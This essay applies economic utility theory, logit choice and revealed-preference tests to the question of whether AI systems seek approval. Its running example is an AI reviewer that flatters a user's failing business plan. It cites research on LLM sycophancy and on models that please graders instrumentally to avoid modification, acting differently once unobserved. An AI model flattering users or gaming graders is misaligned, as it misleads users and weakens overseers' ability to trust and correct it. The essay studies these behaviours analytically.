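# How approval-seeking can enter an AI agent's objective, and how to identify it from behaviour

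## What approval-seeking is, and what a utility function says about it

Approval-seeking is acting so that someone else will judge the agent or its actions favourably. People do it at work, in conversation and when they give to charity in public, and economists treat the wish for a good opinion as something a person weighs against money, effort and comfort. Researchers now ask about it in AI systems, especially language models, because developers train these systems partly on people's ratings of their answers. An economist who studies approval writes down a formula for what a person wants and checks it against the person's choices, but a language model's objective, if it has one, comes out of training and nobody writes it down.

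Take an AI system that reviews business plans. A user uploads a plan for a subscription service that loses money on every customer, and adds that they are thrilled with it and about to resign from their job. The reviewer can write an honest review, which says that the plan fails as it stands, or a flattering one, which calls it promising. It writes the flattering one. At least five explanations fit:

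- The reviewer wants the user to approve of it.
- It is kind, and wants to spare the user's feelings whatever the user thinks of it.
- It takes the user's confidence as evidence. Someone ready to resign over a plan may know something about the market that the document leaves out.
- It wants a high score from a grader (the person, model or program that scores an AI system's output in training or testing) and believes that this grader likes warm reviews.
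- It has no aim in the matter. Its training text holds a great many encouraging replies to excited people, and it continues the pattern.

Treating confidence as evidence is a serious alternative to approval-seeking as an explanation for why models agree with wrong claims. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four recent models factual questions along with a claim supporting a wrong answer, and varied who made the claim. The models followed the claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when it came from the user, which would be odd if they were only seeking the user's approval. But they followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

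There is also evidence for habit. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no training as assistants, with the assistants that developers made from them. Every base model already gave some weight to a claim placed before the question, and more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable speaker's. So training on ratings is not necessary for that kind of deference. People wrote most of the text that base models learn from, often while seeking approval themselves, so a model could copy the manner without the motive. But base models largely did not drop a stated answer because the user objected, while every assistant did. Both teams used multiple-choice questions with a correct answer, which a business plan doesn't have, so neither result shows what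 motivates the reviewer. The results are still reason enough not to infer a motive from flattering text alone.

### Utility as a description of choices

A utility function gives each option a number, with the highest numbers going to the options the agent chooses. If the reviewer always writes an honest review when it could also write a flattering one, a function that gives honesty 2 and flattery 1 describes it. A function that gives them 200 and 1 also describes it, since so far only the order matters. The numbers do not measure pleasure or anything else inside the agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some economists in the 1930s wanted to rid their subject of the older idea of utility as pleasure, and in the formal theories of Ramsey and of von Neumann and Morgenstern, preference is the basic notion and the theorist constructs a utility function from it.

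An agent can therefore maximise a utility function without computing one. Friedman and Savage made this point in 1948 about expected utility theory, in which a chooser weights the utility of each outcome by its probability. They wrote that people "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utility", whether or not they do the calculations. Moscati (2023), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, extends the point to the rival models that psychologists and behavioural economists built to capture real mental processes. He argues that these models also require more mental work than people can plausibly do, and so are best read as "as-if" models. Many behavioural economists disagree. Camerer and Loewenstein, whom Moscati quotes, hold that the final test of a theory is whether it identifies the actual causes of behaviour.

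A utility function with a large term for the user's approval might predict the reviewer's output very well even if nothing in the system represents approval. A reviewer that merely continues a pattern could produce the same data. Whether the system represents approval hardly matters for forecasting next week's reviews under the same conditions, but it matters a good deal for predicting what the reviewer will do once the user can no longer see the review, because a reviewer that seeks approval may then behave differently from one that continues a pattern.

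It is also easy to find a utility function that fits only a few choices. Any single choice maximises a function that assigns 1 to the chosen option and 0 to the rest. Saying that an agent maximises a utility function is informative only when one function has to fit many choices, and economists have worked out which patterns of choice no function can fit.

### Noisy choice and log-odds

Real choosers vary. Given the same plan a hundred times, the reviewer may flatter in thirty runs and tell the truth in seventy, which no strict ranking of the two reviews can describe. The standard repair is the softmax rule, which economists call logit:

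P(i) = exp(μ·v(i)) / Σⱼ exp(μ·v(j))

Here P(i) is the probability that the agent picks option i, v(i) is the utility of that option, and the sum runs over every option open to the agent. The positive number μ sets how sharply choice responds to utility. The agent approaches a strict maximiser, which always picks the best option, as μ grows, and approaches picking every option with equal probability as μ shrinks towards zero.

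Luce derived the formula in 1959 from assumptions about choice probabilities, and McFadden and others later tied it to utilities with a part that the researcher cannot see (Train, *Logit*, 2009). The psychological tradition treated choice itself as random, whereas McFadden treated each person's choice as deterministic and attributed the randomness to what the analyst does not know (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden*, 2000). A language model's choice is often literally random, as in the psychological tradition. The model computes a score for each possible next word or word-piece, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the system draws from them. But those scores apply to bits of text, and they need not measure how much the model values whole reviews.

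With two options, the rule is simpler in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p). The log-odds of flattery equal μ times the difference between the utility of flattery and the utility of honesty. Suppose μ is 1, honesty has a utility of 2 and flattery has a utility of 1. The log-odds of flattery are then −1, and the reviewer flatters 27% of the time. If the user mentions their savings and their hopes, and this adds 2 to the utility of flattery, the log-odds rise to +1 and the rate rises to 73%. A reviewer that values honesty more, at 5, starts at log-odds of −4 and flatters 1.8% of the time. Adding the same 2 to the utility of flattery raises the log-odds to −2 and the rate to 12%.

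In percentage points, the plea looks more than four times as strong with the lenient reviewer (46 points against 10), although it added exactly the same amount to the utility of flattery in both cases. Yao and colleagues therefore use log-odds to measure separately how large a lead the model's own answer has before anyone makes a suggestion, and how much the suggestion reduces that lead. A model that rarely changes its answer may give the user's claim as much weight as any other model does, but have started with a larger lead.

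Doubling the scale parameter μ while halving every utility leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so choices alone cannot distinguish a reviewer that cares little from one that is merely erratic. Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter* states formally that the data identify only the product of μ and each weight in the utility function. The ratio of two weights can still be identified because μ cancels, so it makes more sense to ask how much approval counts relative to accuracy than how much it counts on its own.

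The rule also treats near-copies as separate options. Suppose the reviewer is equally likely to choose an honest draft or a flattering one. If we add a second flattering draft with the same message and utility but different wording, the probability of honesty drops from a half to a third, although the reviewer's inclinations have not changed. The Academy describes McFadden's remedy, nested models, in which the agent can be thought of as choosing in stages, here the verdict first and then the wording. Agents that produce text can word every verdict in thousands of ways, so some such grouping is hard to avoid.

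For one fixed set of options, any list of probabilities above zero fits the rule exactly if each option's utility is the logarithm of its probability. As with strict choice, the rule constrains behaviour only when the same utilities have to hold across different situations.

### Approval and its neighbours

Approval here means a favourable judgement of the agent or its action by an evaluator, who may be a peer, a user, a developer or a grader. The reviewer that wants a high score from its grader is therefore also seeking approval, but from a different party than the reviewer that wants the user to like it. The two reviewers behave differently when the grader and the user disagree. For example, if the grader rewards candour and the user prefers flattery, the reviewer seeking a high score will be candid while the other keeps flattering the user.

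A kind reviewer aims to make the user fare or feel better. Comforting reviews usually earn thanks, so a kind reviewer and an approval-seeking one tend to act the same way. They differ when a user is easily hurt but respects only harsh critics. The kind reviewer is gentle with this user and loses their respect, while the approval-seeker is harsh in order to gain it.

Status is the agent's standing relative to others. If every reviewer on a platform earns five stars, each has its users' approval but none has gained status over the others. An approval-seeker may then have nothing left to strive for, though a status-seeker still would. Self-image needs no audience, so a reviewer that wants to think of itself as honest has the same reason to write the honest review even if nobody will ever learn who wrote it.

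An agent can also want approval for its own sake or for what approval brings. A waiter who smiles for the tip wants approval instrumentally. If he would also be hurt by a cold look from a customer who has already paid, he wants it terminally as well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) make this distinction for AI systems in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A terminal reward-seeker wants the grader's approval for its own sake, while an instrumental one seeks it to protect some other objective, for instance by keeping developers from modifying it or by gaining influence later. Both do what they believe the grader rewards as long as the grader is watching and its verdict has consequences. Once the verdict can no longer affect anything else the agent cares about, an instrumental reward-seeker has no reason to keep pleasing the grader.

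Sycophancy can be defined by behaviour alone. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts a reply as sycophantic agreement when the model repeats a user's false claim, and as sycophantic praise when the model adds exaggerated compliments, whether or not the claim is correct. Other definitions include motive, such as Cotra's 2021 description of sycophants as people who want to do whatever makes someone happy in the short term, quoted in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026). The behavioural definition is more useful here because it leaves the cause open. Two models can get the same sycophancy score for different reasons, as *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) points out, and a fix that works on one need not work on the other. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) separates substantive sycophancy, in which the model's judgement shifts with the user's signals, from social sycophancy, which need not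 involve any change of judgement. It would be social sycophancy if the business reviewer rated the plan as hopeless in a private note but told the user it was promising.

### Reward in training and the objective that results

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for turning a base model into an assistant, is why people suspect approval-seeking in particular. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks and score new answers. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Shapira and colleagues note from earlier work that human raters and the models that imitate them both give higher marks to answers that affirm the user.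 RLHF can therefore reward agreement with a user who is wrong.

RLHF pushes a model's parameters towards higher predicted approval, but the resulting model may not have approval among its own aims. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) does not make this distinction when it repeats the common description that models "learn to optimize for human approval". Højmark and colleagues describe a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. Running right had led to the coin in training, so both aims earned the same reward. They add that a model can reliably earn high reward without representing reward, and they reserve "reward-seeking" for models that represent the grader and let their beliefs about it guide what they do.

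A reward model that scores only the text of the flattering review will likewise give it the same score whichever of the five explanations is true. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) concludes that AI sycophancy is altogether different from human sycophancy. It calls the human kind deliberate and goal-directed, and traces the AI kind to architecture, training data and optimisation objectives. That may be right about many systems, but if a system did have a goal, it would have acquired it through training, so tracing sycophancy to training does not rule out a goal.

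Asking whether the reviewer seeks approval therefore raises three questions. The first is theoretical and asks whether a utility function can include a term for approval, which depends on someone else's state of mind, alongside accuracy and the other terms. The second is about evidence, and is whether any set of observed choices, however large, could determine the weight on that term and separate it from kindness, deference and habit. The third is whether this particular reviewer has such a term and how much weight it has, which only tests on that reviewer can answer.

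## Writing approval and status as terms in a utility function

A utility function can contain anything that varies with the agent's choice, so it can include a term for approval. Specifying what approval depends on is harder. Economists have modelled it as depending on the action itself, on what an audience concludes about the person who acted, and on how that person compares with everyone else.

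### A fixed amount of approval for each action

The simplest function adds approval to whatever else the agent gets out of acting:

U(a) = π(a) + λ·A(a)

Here a is the action, U(a) is its utility, π(a) is the agent's own payoff, A(a) is the approval the action earns, and λ is the weight on approval relative to the payoff. *A Social Exchange Approach to Voluntary Cooperation* (Holländer, 1990) presents an early economic model with a similar idea. People in the model cooperate because they want social approval, which Holländer treats as an emotional activity. The model has a single Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. In the model, voluntary cooperation falls when a market for the collective good opens or when the government intervenes.

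*The self according to others* (2020) traces the idea to Bernard Mandeville and Adam Smith, and proposes a simple utility function that includes both social approbation and material self-interest. Approval encourages people to follow social norms, so a self-interested person may contribute to a common project even without the threat of a fine. The argument depends on norms serving common interests. If the norm is to praise a friend's business plan, the same wish for approval would lead to flattery.

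For the business-plan reviewer, let accuracy be the payoff, and put accuracy and approval on scales from 0 to 1. The honest review has an accuracy of 1 and earns approval of 0.2. The flattering review has an accuracy of 0.4 and earns 0.9. Let v now stand for visibility, the probability that the user reads the review and knows who wrote it. Then:

U = accuracy + λ·v·approval

U(honest) = 1 + 0.2λv

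U(flattering) = 0.4 + 0.9λv

Flattery lowers accuracy by 0.6 and raises approval by 0.7, so the reviewer flatters when λv exceeds 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. With a λ of 1, it flatters if the chance that the user will read the review is above 86%, and is honest if the chance is lower. With a λ of 2, the threshold falls to 43%. With a λ of 0.8, the reviewer is always honest, even though it gives approval nearly as much weight as accuracy. Under the softmax rule, the change is gradual. With μ and λ both at 1, the reviewer flatters 52% of the time when the user is sure to read the review and 35% of the time when nobody will.

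If the user doesn't read the review, they keep the opinion they already had. That opinion is the same whichever review the reviewer wrote, so it drops out of the comparison. This is why we can multiply by v without assuming that an unread review earns no approval. We can interpret the size of λ only if we know the scales. If we scored approval out of 5 instead of out of 1, the same reviewer would have a λ one-fifth as large.

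This function doesn't explain why an action earns the approval it does, or when people will care. *Social Approval, Competition, and Cooperation* makes this criticism of Holländer, who argued that approval promotes cooperation if people value it enough but did not say in which environments they would. In the paper's laboratory experiment, people who were competing valued approval highly, but only when the winners earned visible rewards through it. The paper concludes that the value of approval is tied to what it signals to other people. A fixed number A(a) can't capture this, because it stays the same whatever anyone infers from the action.

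### Approval as what an audience believes

Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, put the audience's inference into the utility function. They consider someone deciding how much to contribute to a good cause while other people try to work out what sort of person would contribute that much. With some of their letters changed to avoid clashes, the person maximises:

U(a) = (g + m·y)·a − C(a) + v·[γ₁·E(g | a, y) − γ₂·E(m | a, y)]

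The person contributes an amount a, which takes C(a) in effort or time. Each unit of contribution brings a payment y, which may be zero. The person values contributing for its own sake at g and values money at m. Nobody else can see g or m. E(g | a, y) is the audience's best estimate of g after seeing the person contribute a at payment y, and E(m | a, y) is its estimate of m. The weights γ₁ and γ₂ are zero or positive, and measure how much the person wants to look generous and to avoid looking greedy, respectively. The image term is v times the expression in square brackets. Visibility is broader here than in the reviewer example, since Bénabou and Tirole let it cover the chance that others observe the act, how many people hear about it and how long the record lasts.

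Approval now depends on what the audience infers from an action, and that inference can change while the action stays the same. Giving blood for nothing suggests generosity, but doing it for a fee could equally well suggest a need for cash. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Mellström and Johannesson with 238 people who could join a blood-donor programme. Without payment, 52% of the women joined. When the experimenters offered about $7, only 30% did, and when the women could pass the fee on to a charity, 53% did. Among men the corresponding rates were 28%, 37% and 33%, and the increase with payment was not statistically significant. If A(a) were fixed and people liked money at all, a payment could only have increased the women's rate, whereas the image term allows it to fall. But to explain the difference between the sexes, Bénabou and Tirole have to assume that women care more about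 seeming compassionate, which the experiment did not measure.

Publicity similarly weakens its own effect. More visibility gives people more reason to do good deeds, but if some people care about their image more than others, it also makes the audience suspect that a good deed was done for show. In one version of the model, the average reputational incentive eventually grows only with the cube root of visibility, so doubling the incentive takes eight times the visibility. In the reviewer's formula above, by contrast, doubling v doubles the value of approval.

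The same mathematics can describe self-image. People remember their actions better than their motives, so a person may later judge their own character from what they did, much as a stranger would. The audience is then the person's future self, and v depends on how likely they are to forget their motives. On this reading, making an action private would not remove the image term.

Bursztyn and Jensen (2017), in *Social Image and Economic Behavior in the Field*, adapted this function for researchers who run experiments outside the laboratory. In their version a person is one of two types, high or low, and the group prefers the high type. The image term S is:

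S = λ·E(ω)·Pr(high | a)

Pr(high | a) is the probability that the group assigns to the person being the high type after seeing action a. ω is how desirable the group finds that type, and E(ω) is the person's guess at ω, since they may misjudge what the group admires. The weight λ measures how much the person cares about this group's view. It is positive for a conformist, zero for someone indifferent and negative for a contrarian, who would rather the group thought the opposite. Total utility is S plus the ordinary benefits of the action, minus its costs, plus a random part that the researcher can't see.

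This formula separates two reasons for flattery that a single approval weight would combine. An agent may flatter because it cares a lot about a user's opinion, or because it believes that this user cares a lot about warmth. Only the product λ·E(ω) affects the choice, so telling the two reasons apart requires information about what the agent believes. Bursztyn and Jensen also leave open whether people want a good image for its own sake or for what it brings, since the formula is the same in both cases.

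### Utility that depends on beliefs

Ordinary game theory attaches utilities to outcomes, meaning what everyone did and what everyone received. *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2020) lists altruism, dislike of inequality and the warm glow of giving among the motives this approach can represent. It can't represent a concern for image, because two outcomes can match in every act and payment and still differ in what the audience thinks. *Psychological games and sequential rationality* (Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1989) introduced a framework for such cases, in which utility depends on people's beliefs as well as on what happens. *Dynamic psychological games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2009) developed it further. The modeller can't fix these beliefs in advance, because they have to be consistent with how people in the game behave.

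Battigalli and Dufwenberg's 2020 survey gives the example of a traveller who feels guilty about letting a taxi driver down. Her utility is the money she keeps, minus θ for each unit by which her tip falls short of what the driver expects. If θ is greater than 1, she tips exactly what she thinks he expects. She tips 2 if she thinks he expects 2 and 5 if she thinks he expects 5, so no fixed ranking of tips can describe her preferences.

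Geanakoplos and his co-authors showed that payoffs attached only to outcomes cannot always reproduce such behaviour. In their example, a woman sends a friend either flowers or chocolates and enjoys surprising him. If she always sent one, he would come to expect it and she would switch to the other, so the only equilibrium is for her to send each half the time. But an ordinary finite game in which only one person acts always has an equilibrium where that person makes a definite choice, so no set of payoffs attached to flowers and chocolates can reproduce her situation.

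The reviewer is in the same position if users discount praise they expect. Let q be the probability that the user assigns to this reviewer flattering a bad plan, and suppose that a flattering review earns approval of 0.9 − 0.6q, while an honest one still earns 0.2. With λv at 1, flattery is worth 1.3 and honesty 1.2 when the user expects honesty (q = 0). When the user is certain of flattery (q = 1), flattery is worth 0.7 and honesty is still worth 1.2. The reviewer therefore gains by switching once the user has learned to expect either habit. The user's expectation can stay accurate only if the reviewer flatters one bad plan in six, because both reviews are then worth 1.2.

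An analyst who kept the approval of flattery fixed at 0.9 would underestimate λv for this reviewer. Seeing mostly honest reviews, they would put it below 0.86, when it is actually 1. If they fitted the softmax rule with μ set to 1, they would estimate λv at about −1.4 and conclude that the reviewer dislikes approval.

Expectations can also push the other way. Where every reviewer gushes, users may read a plainly honest review as contempt. Suppose flattery earns 0.2 more approval than honesty among users who expect honesty, but 0.8 more among users who expect flattery. Flattery still loses 0.6 in accuracy, so with λv at 1 the reviewer is honest with users who expect honesty and flatters users who expect flattery. Both habits sustain themselves, and someone who compared a platform of each kind might wrongly conclude that their reviewers had different approval weights.

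Bénabou and Tirole show that this can happen without anyone valuing conformity. Suppose people either contribute or don't, and their generosity g runs from 0 to 1 with a density of 2g, so generous people are more common than mean ones and the average is 2/3. For illustration, let contributing cost 5 after any payment, and let the weight on looking generous, including visibility, be 9. If everyone contributes, the audience takes a contributor to be average and anyone who refuses to be the least generous type, with a g of 0. The difference in image is worth 9 × 2/3 = 6, which exceeds the cost, so even the least generous person contributes. If nobody contributes, the audience takes a person who abstains to be average and would take a lone contributor to be the most generous type, with a g of 1. The difference is then worth only 9 × 1/3 = 3. Even the most generous person, who gets another 1 from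 the act itself, would gain only 4, which is less than the cost, and so doesn't contribute.

So the same people with the same tastes can all contribute or all abstain. Whether this happens depends on how generosity is distributed. If people are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the gap in image between contributors and abstainers is the same however many contribute, so there is only one equilibrium. Bénabou and Tirole generally find that several norms are more likely when a few people are unusually selfish, because everyone else has a reason to avoid being mistaken for them. When a few people are unusually generous instead, each additional contributor makes contributing less of a distinction, and behaviour tends to settle at a single level.

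### Status as rank or relative consumption

One simple way to write status into a utility function compares a person with the average:

U = u(c) + λ·(c − c̄)

Here c is the person's consumption, u(c) is what they enjoy about it regardless of anyone else, and c̄ is the average consumption in their group. Another way uses rank:

U = u(c) + λ·s(r)

where r is the share of the group below this person and s converts rank into felt status. The two can disagree. Take three reviewers with average ratings of 4.0, 4.5 and 4.9 stars. If the middle one climbs to 4.8, it gains on the average but is still second.

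The shape of s also affects behaviour. Bénabou and Tirole describe a model by Corneo in which reputation depends on a person's perceived rank in altruism. Corneo calls s conformist if it is steep at the bottom and flat at the top, so that people mostly want to avoid coming last, and elitist if it is steep at the top, so that they mostly want to come first. An elitist reviewer in the middle of a large field might make no effort to move up one place, and a test run only on such reviewers would show no concern for status.

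If a public leaderboard settles the ranking, ordinary game theory can deal with status, since the ranking is a fact about what everyone did. If status lies in other people's opinions, beliefs matter again. Battigalli and Dufwenberg's survey presents a special case of a 1994 model by Bernheim in which people choose how bright their clothes should be, on a scale from 0 to 2. Each person has a private ideal t, and the fashionable ideal is 1. Someone who wears brightness c gets:

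U = −(t − c)² − (1 − t̂)²

where t̂ is the ideal that observers infer from the clothes. A person whose ideal is 0 loses 1 by dressing fashionably. If they wear 0 instead, and observers correctly infer their ideal, they lose 1 in status, so they gain nothing by standing out. Everyone wearing 1 is therefore an equilibrium, provided that observers take anyone who dresses differently to have an extreme ideal. But if observers are going to find out everyone's real ideal later, clothes can no longer change t̂, and all of them wear what they like. The people, the clothes and the weights are the same in both versions. Only what the audience eventually learns has changed, and in an ordinary game that would make no difference to anyone's choice.

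### Choices the modeller has to make

To apply these formulas to a real agent, a modeller must first specify whose approval counts. Bursztyn and Jensen point out that an action may please one group and displease another, as when a pupil's classmates look down on the studying that employers reward. The reviewer may also have two audiences, a user and a grader. Suppose the grader's approval is 0.9 for the honest review and 0.2 for the flattering one, the reverse of the user's, and the reviewer gives each audience a weight of 2, including visibility. Honesty is then worth 3.2 and flattery 2.6. The two audiences' effects cancel, so the gap of 0.6 comes from accuracy alone. A modeller who left out the grader would conclude from the honest reviews that the reviewer cares little about approval, when it cares more about either audience's approval than about accuracy.

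The modeller must next decide what the user approves of. A user may like a kind message, or may like a reviewer they believe has good judgement. If they value good judgement, flattery works only as long as they don't know how bad the plan is. Suppose that approval for the flattering review drops from 0.9 to 0.1 if the user finds out before judging the reviewer. With λv at 1, a one-in-eight chance of discovery cancels flattery's advantage. A modeller who treated approval as a fixed response to warm words would wrongly predict flattery towards users who soon learn how their plans turned out.

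Visibility, v, should be the agent's own estimate of the probability that its action will be seen. If a reviewer with a λ of 2 thinks there is only a 40% chance that the user will read the review, λv is 0.8, which is below the threshold of 0.86, so it writes the honest review. A modeller who knows that users read every review, and so sets v to 1, will wrongly conclude that λ is below 0.86. An agent that suspects someone is always watching can also be misread, because it may behave identically in public and in private and so appear not to care about approval at all.

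The approval values also need to come from something other than the agent's choices. In the reviewer's case, a modeller could ask users to rate both reviews. If the modeller instead infers A(a) from the agent's behaviour, assuming that whatever it chose must have earned more approval, the function fits anything the agent does. Even measured approval may depend on the alternatives to an action. An honest review can earn more credit when the user knows that the reviewer could have flattered them, so the agent's choice then depends on which other options it had.

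## Testing whether the choices fit any such function

Estimating an approval weight makes sense only if some utility function describes the agent's choices. An analyst can check this without assuming any formula for the function, because some combinations of choices are inconsistent with every utility function.

### Choices that contradict each other

An agent that picks A when it could have picked B reveals a preference for A over B. Under the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), it must not pick B on another occasion when A is available. WARP compares only two options at a time, so it can miss a cycle. Suppose the business-plan reviewer picks an honest draft over a tactful one, the tactful draft over a flattering one, and the flattering draft over the honest one. These choices satisfy WARP, but no set of scores for the drafts is consistent with all three.

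The generalised axiom (GARP) also catches cycles. It applies when options have prices and the agent has a limited budget. If a chain of choices ranks A at least as high as B, then A must not have cost less than B when the agent picked B. A may have cost the same, since an agent can pick either of two equally good options that both use up the budget.

Suppose the reviewer has 12 sentences to divide between explaining a plan's problems and praising its merits. In a plan written in plain language, a problem takes one sentence to explain and a merit takes two. In a technical plan, a problem takes two sentences and a merit takes one. One reviewer covers 6 problems and 3 merits in the plain plan, and 4 of each in the technical plan. It could have covered 4 of each in the plain plan with the same 12 sentences, so it reveals a preference for 6 and 3. Covering 6 and 3 in the technical plan would have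 taken 15 sentences, which is over the budget, so choosing 4 of each there doesn't contradict that preference and the choices pass the test.

Another reviewer covers 2 problems and 5 merits in the plain plan, but 5 problems and 2 merits in the technical one. Each mix would have taken only 9 sentences in the other plan, leaving three to spare, so the reviewer rejected each mix in favour of the other when it could have chosen either. These choices fail both WARP and GARP. However much the reviewer cares about candour or praise, it can't prefer each mix to the other.

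Every utility maximiser that always wants more of at least something satisfies GARP. Afriat's theorem, from 1967, adds the converse. If a finite set of choices from budgets satisfies GARP, there is a utility function that gives every chosen bundle the highest utility within its budget. There is even one that is continuous, increases with the amount of each good, and is concave, which roughly means that extra units add less and less. To find out whether such a function exists, the analyst looks for a utility u for each chosen bundle and a positive number k for each budget, such that for every pair of occasions s and t:

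u(s) − u(t) ≤ k(t)·[cost of bundle s on occasion t − cost of bundle t on occasion t]

The plain plan is occasion 1 and the technical plan is occasion 2. For the consistent reviewer, the conditions are u(2) − u(1) ≤ 0 and u(1) − u(2) ≤ 3·k(2), and setting u(1) and k(2) to 1 and u(2) to 0 satisfies both. For the inconsistent reviewer, the conditions are u(2) − u(1) ≤ −3·k(1) and u(1) − u(2) ≤ −3·k(2). No numbers satisfy both, because the two differences would have to be negative but they add up to zero.

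Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, recommends checks of this kind for AI systems, partly because they need no human labels or correct answers. He also points out that once a set of choices passes GARP, no further test of the same data can show that the agent wasn't maximising some utility function, though many functions may fit.

A single contradiction is enough to fail, so economists also measure how serious a failure is. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) counts a rejected bundle as available only if it would have cost no more than a fraction e of the budget. The index is the highest e, up to 1, below which no contradiction remains. For the inconsistent reviewer it is 0.75, because each rejected mix would have taken 9 of the 12 sentences. A CCEI of 1 normally means that the choices pass, but Andrews notes that the index can also be 1 when GARP fails, if a rejected bundle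 would have cost exactly the whole budget. Other indices measure how much money a trader could extract from the agent by exploiting its contradictions. They are positive exactly when GARP fails, but can jump after a tiny change in a choice.

### Generosity as a consistent preference

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, ran the test on 176 economics students, who divided tokens between themselves and an anonymous fellow student. The price of giving varied because a token could be worth more to the student who kept it or to the one who received it. In one decision, a student had 40 tokens worth 3 points each if kept and 1 point each if passed on, and in another the values were reversed. Students in four sessions made eight such decisions each, and those in a fifth made eleven. Points were worth 10 cents each, and the experimenters carried out one randomly selected decision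 per student.

Only 18 students broke any of the revealed-preference axioms, and for 14 of them an arbitrarily small change in their choices would have removed the GARP violation. Three had a CCEI below 0.95. Andreoni and Miller took that threshold from Hal Varian and noted that there is no natural cut-off. The lowest CCEI, 0.83, belonged to a student who chose one division over another in one decision and did the reverse in a different decision, much like the inconsistent reviewer.

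A high pass rate would mean little if the budgets gave people few chances to contradict themselves. Andreoni and Miller therefore simulated 50,000 people who chose at random. Of these, 78.1% violated the axioms on the eight budgets and 94.7% did on the eleven budgets, so the students' consistency was very unlikely to be luck. Real people do not always choose consistently, however. Andreoni and Miller cite an earlier study by Mattei, with eight goods and 20 budgets, in which between 30% and 50% of people violated GARP.

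*The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) proves that if the number of observed choices stays fixed, GARP gradually stops excluding random behaviour as the number of goods grows, provided that relative prices don't become extreme. So if a researcher describes reviews by dozens of attributes, such as warmth, length and candour, but observes only a handful of choices, almost any behaviour would pass the test. Language models can answer thousands of questions cheaply, though, which Andrews counts as an advantage over human subjects.

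A simple function exactly fitted the choices of 43% of the students. Forty kept everything, 25 always equalised the two payoffs, and 11 gave the tokens to whoever would get more from them. In the fifth session, Andreoni and Miller also looked for a dislike of being behind. They gave students fixed divisions, such as 10 points for the student and 130 for the other person, and let them choose how many cents a point was worth. Some students lowered the value, and so their own earnings, to reduce the other person's. Andreoni and Miller found such preferences in 23% of subjects. These preferences were still orderly enough to represent with a utility function, possibly one with a status term like those above.

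The students made all their decisions under the same anonymity. Andreoni and Miller wrote utility as a function of the two payoffs and acknowledged that the function might change with features of the situation, including anonymity, but left those changes to later research. A student who gave out of kindness and one who gave to look good to the experimenters could therefore have made the same choices, passed the test and fit the same function.

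### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen gave an example in which good manners lead someone to violate WARP. A polite guest takes an apple when two are left in the bowl but takes nothing when only one is left. No utility function defined on "apple" and "nothing" can produce both choices, though the guest is not confused.

Describing the options more fully removes the contradiction. Taking one of two apples is harmless, but taking the last apple in front of others looks greedy, so they are different options. If an apple is worth 1 to the guest and looking greedy is worth −1.5, the approval function from the previous section predicts both choices.

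But an analyst who may redescribe options at will can make any set of choices look consistent. The inconsistent reviewer, who seemed to prefer each mix of problems and merits to the other, becomes consistent if the analyst treats "5 problems in a technical plan" and "5 problems in a plain plan" as different things. In the extreme, the analyst includes the whole menu and the date in every option's description. No option then appears twice, so no choice can contradict another, and passing the test is no evidence about the agent.

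As with the approval values in the previous section, the analyst can avoid this problem by fixing what gains or loses approval before looking at the choices. Suppose the analyst assumes that the guest loses approval only by taking the last piece while others watch. Taking an apple from two and taking one from three are then the same option, so a guest who does the first but refuses the second violates WARP, and the analyst can't appeal to manners to explain it. The assumption also rules out a guest who leaves the last apple when alone but takes it when others watch. Refusing it alone would mean that an apple is worth nothing to the guest, who would then have no reason to accept disapproval to get one.

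The words "in front of others" also distinguish an approval term from other refined descriptions. A guest who leaves the last apple even when the kitchen is empty may be saving it for someone or following a rule about last pieces. Their choices may be just as consistent once the analyst distinguishes last apples from other apples, but that description doesn't involve other people's opinion of the guest.

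### Axioms for shame, pride and status

Several economists have stated axioms about choice and proved that an agent satisfies them exactly when a particular kind of utility function, with an image term, describes the agent. The axioms can therefore be used to test whether choices fit such a function, as GARP is used for choices among ordinary goods.

Dillenberger and Sadowski (2012), in *Ashamed to be selfish*, start with a choice between menus, each a set of ways to divide money between the chooser and a passive recipient. The chooser picks a menu unobserved, then picks a division from it while the recipient watches. The chooser feels shame if they pick any division other than the one they consider normatively best. Dillenberger and Sadowski prove that such choices identify the chooser's private ranking of divisions, their norm and their shame.

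The menu stage is informative because an extra option never hurts an agent with an ordinary utility function, who can simply ignore it. Suppose one menu only allows keeping $10, and a larger one also allows splitting the money equally. Someone who would split the money out of kindness prefers the larger menu, while someone who would split it only out of shame prefers the smaller one, which lets them keep the $10 without disappointing anybody. Given the larger menu, both would share, so an observer who saw only the second stage could not distinguish them. An earlier version of *Ashamed to be Selfish* identifies a condition under which shame can mimic altruism.

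A person may also avoid options for fear of temptation, as a dieter avoids a restaurant with good desserts. Which option they want removed helps distinguish temptation from shame. Someone ashamed to keep the money has a reason to remove the generous option that would make keeping it look bad, whereas someone tempted to be selfish has a reason to remove the selfish option. *Social Image Concern and Reference Point Formation* (Hashidate, 2020) combines both reactions and pride in one model and relates them to violations of WARP.

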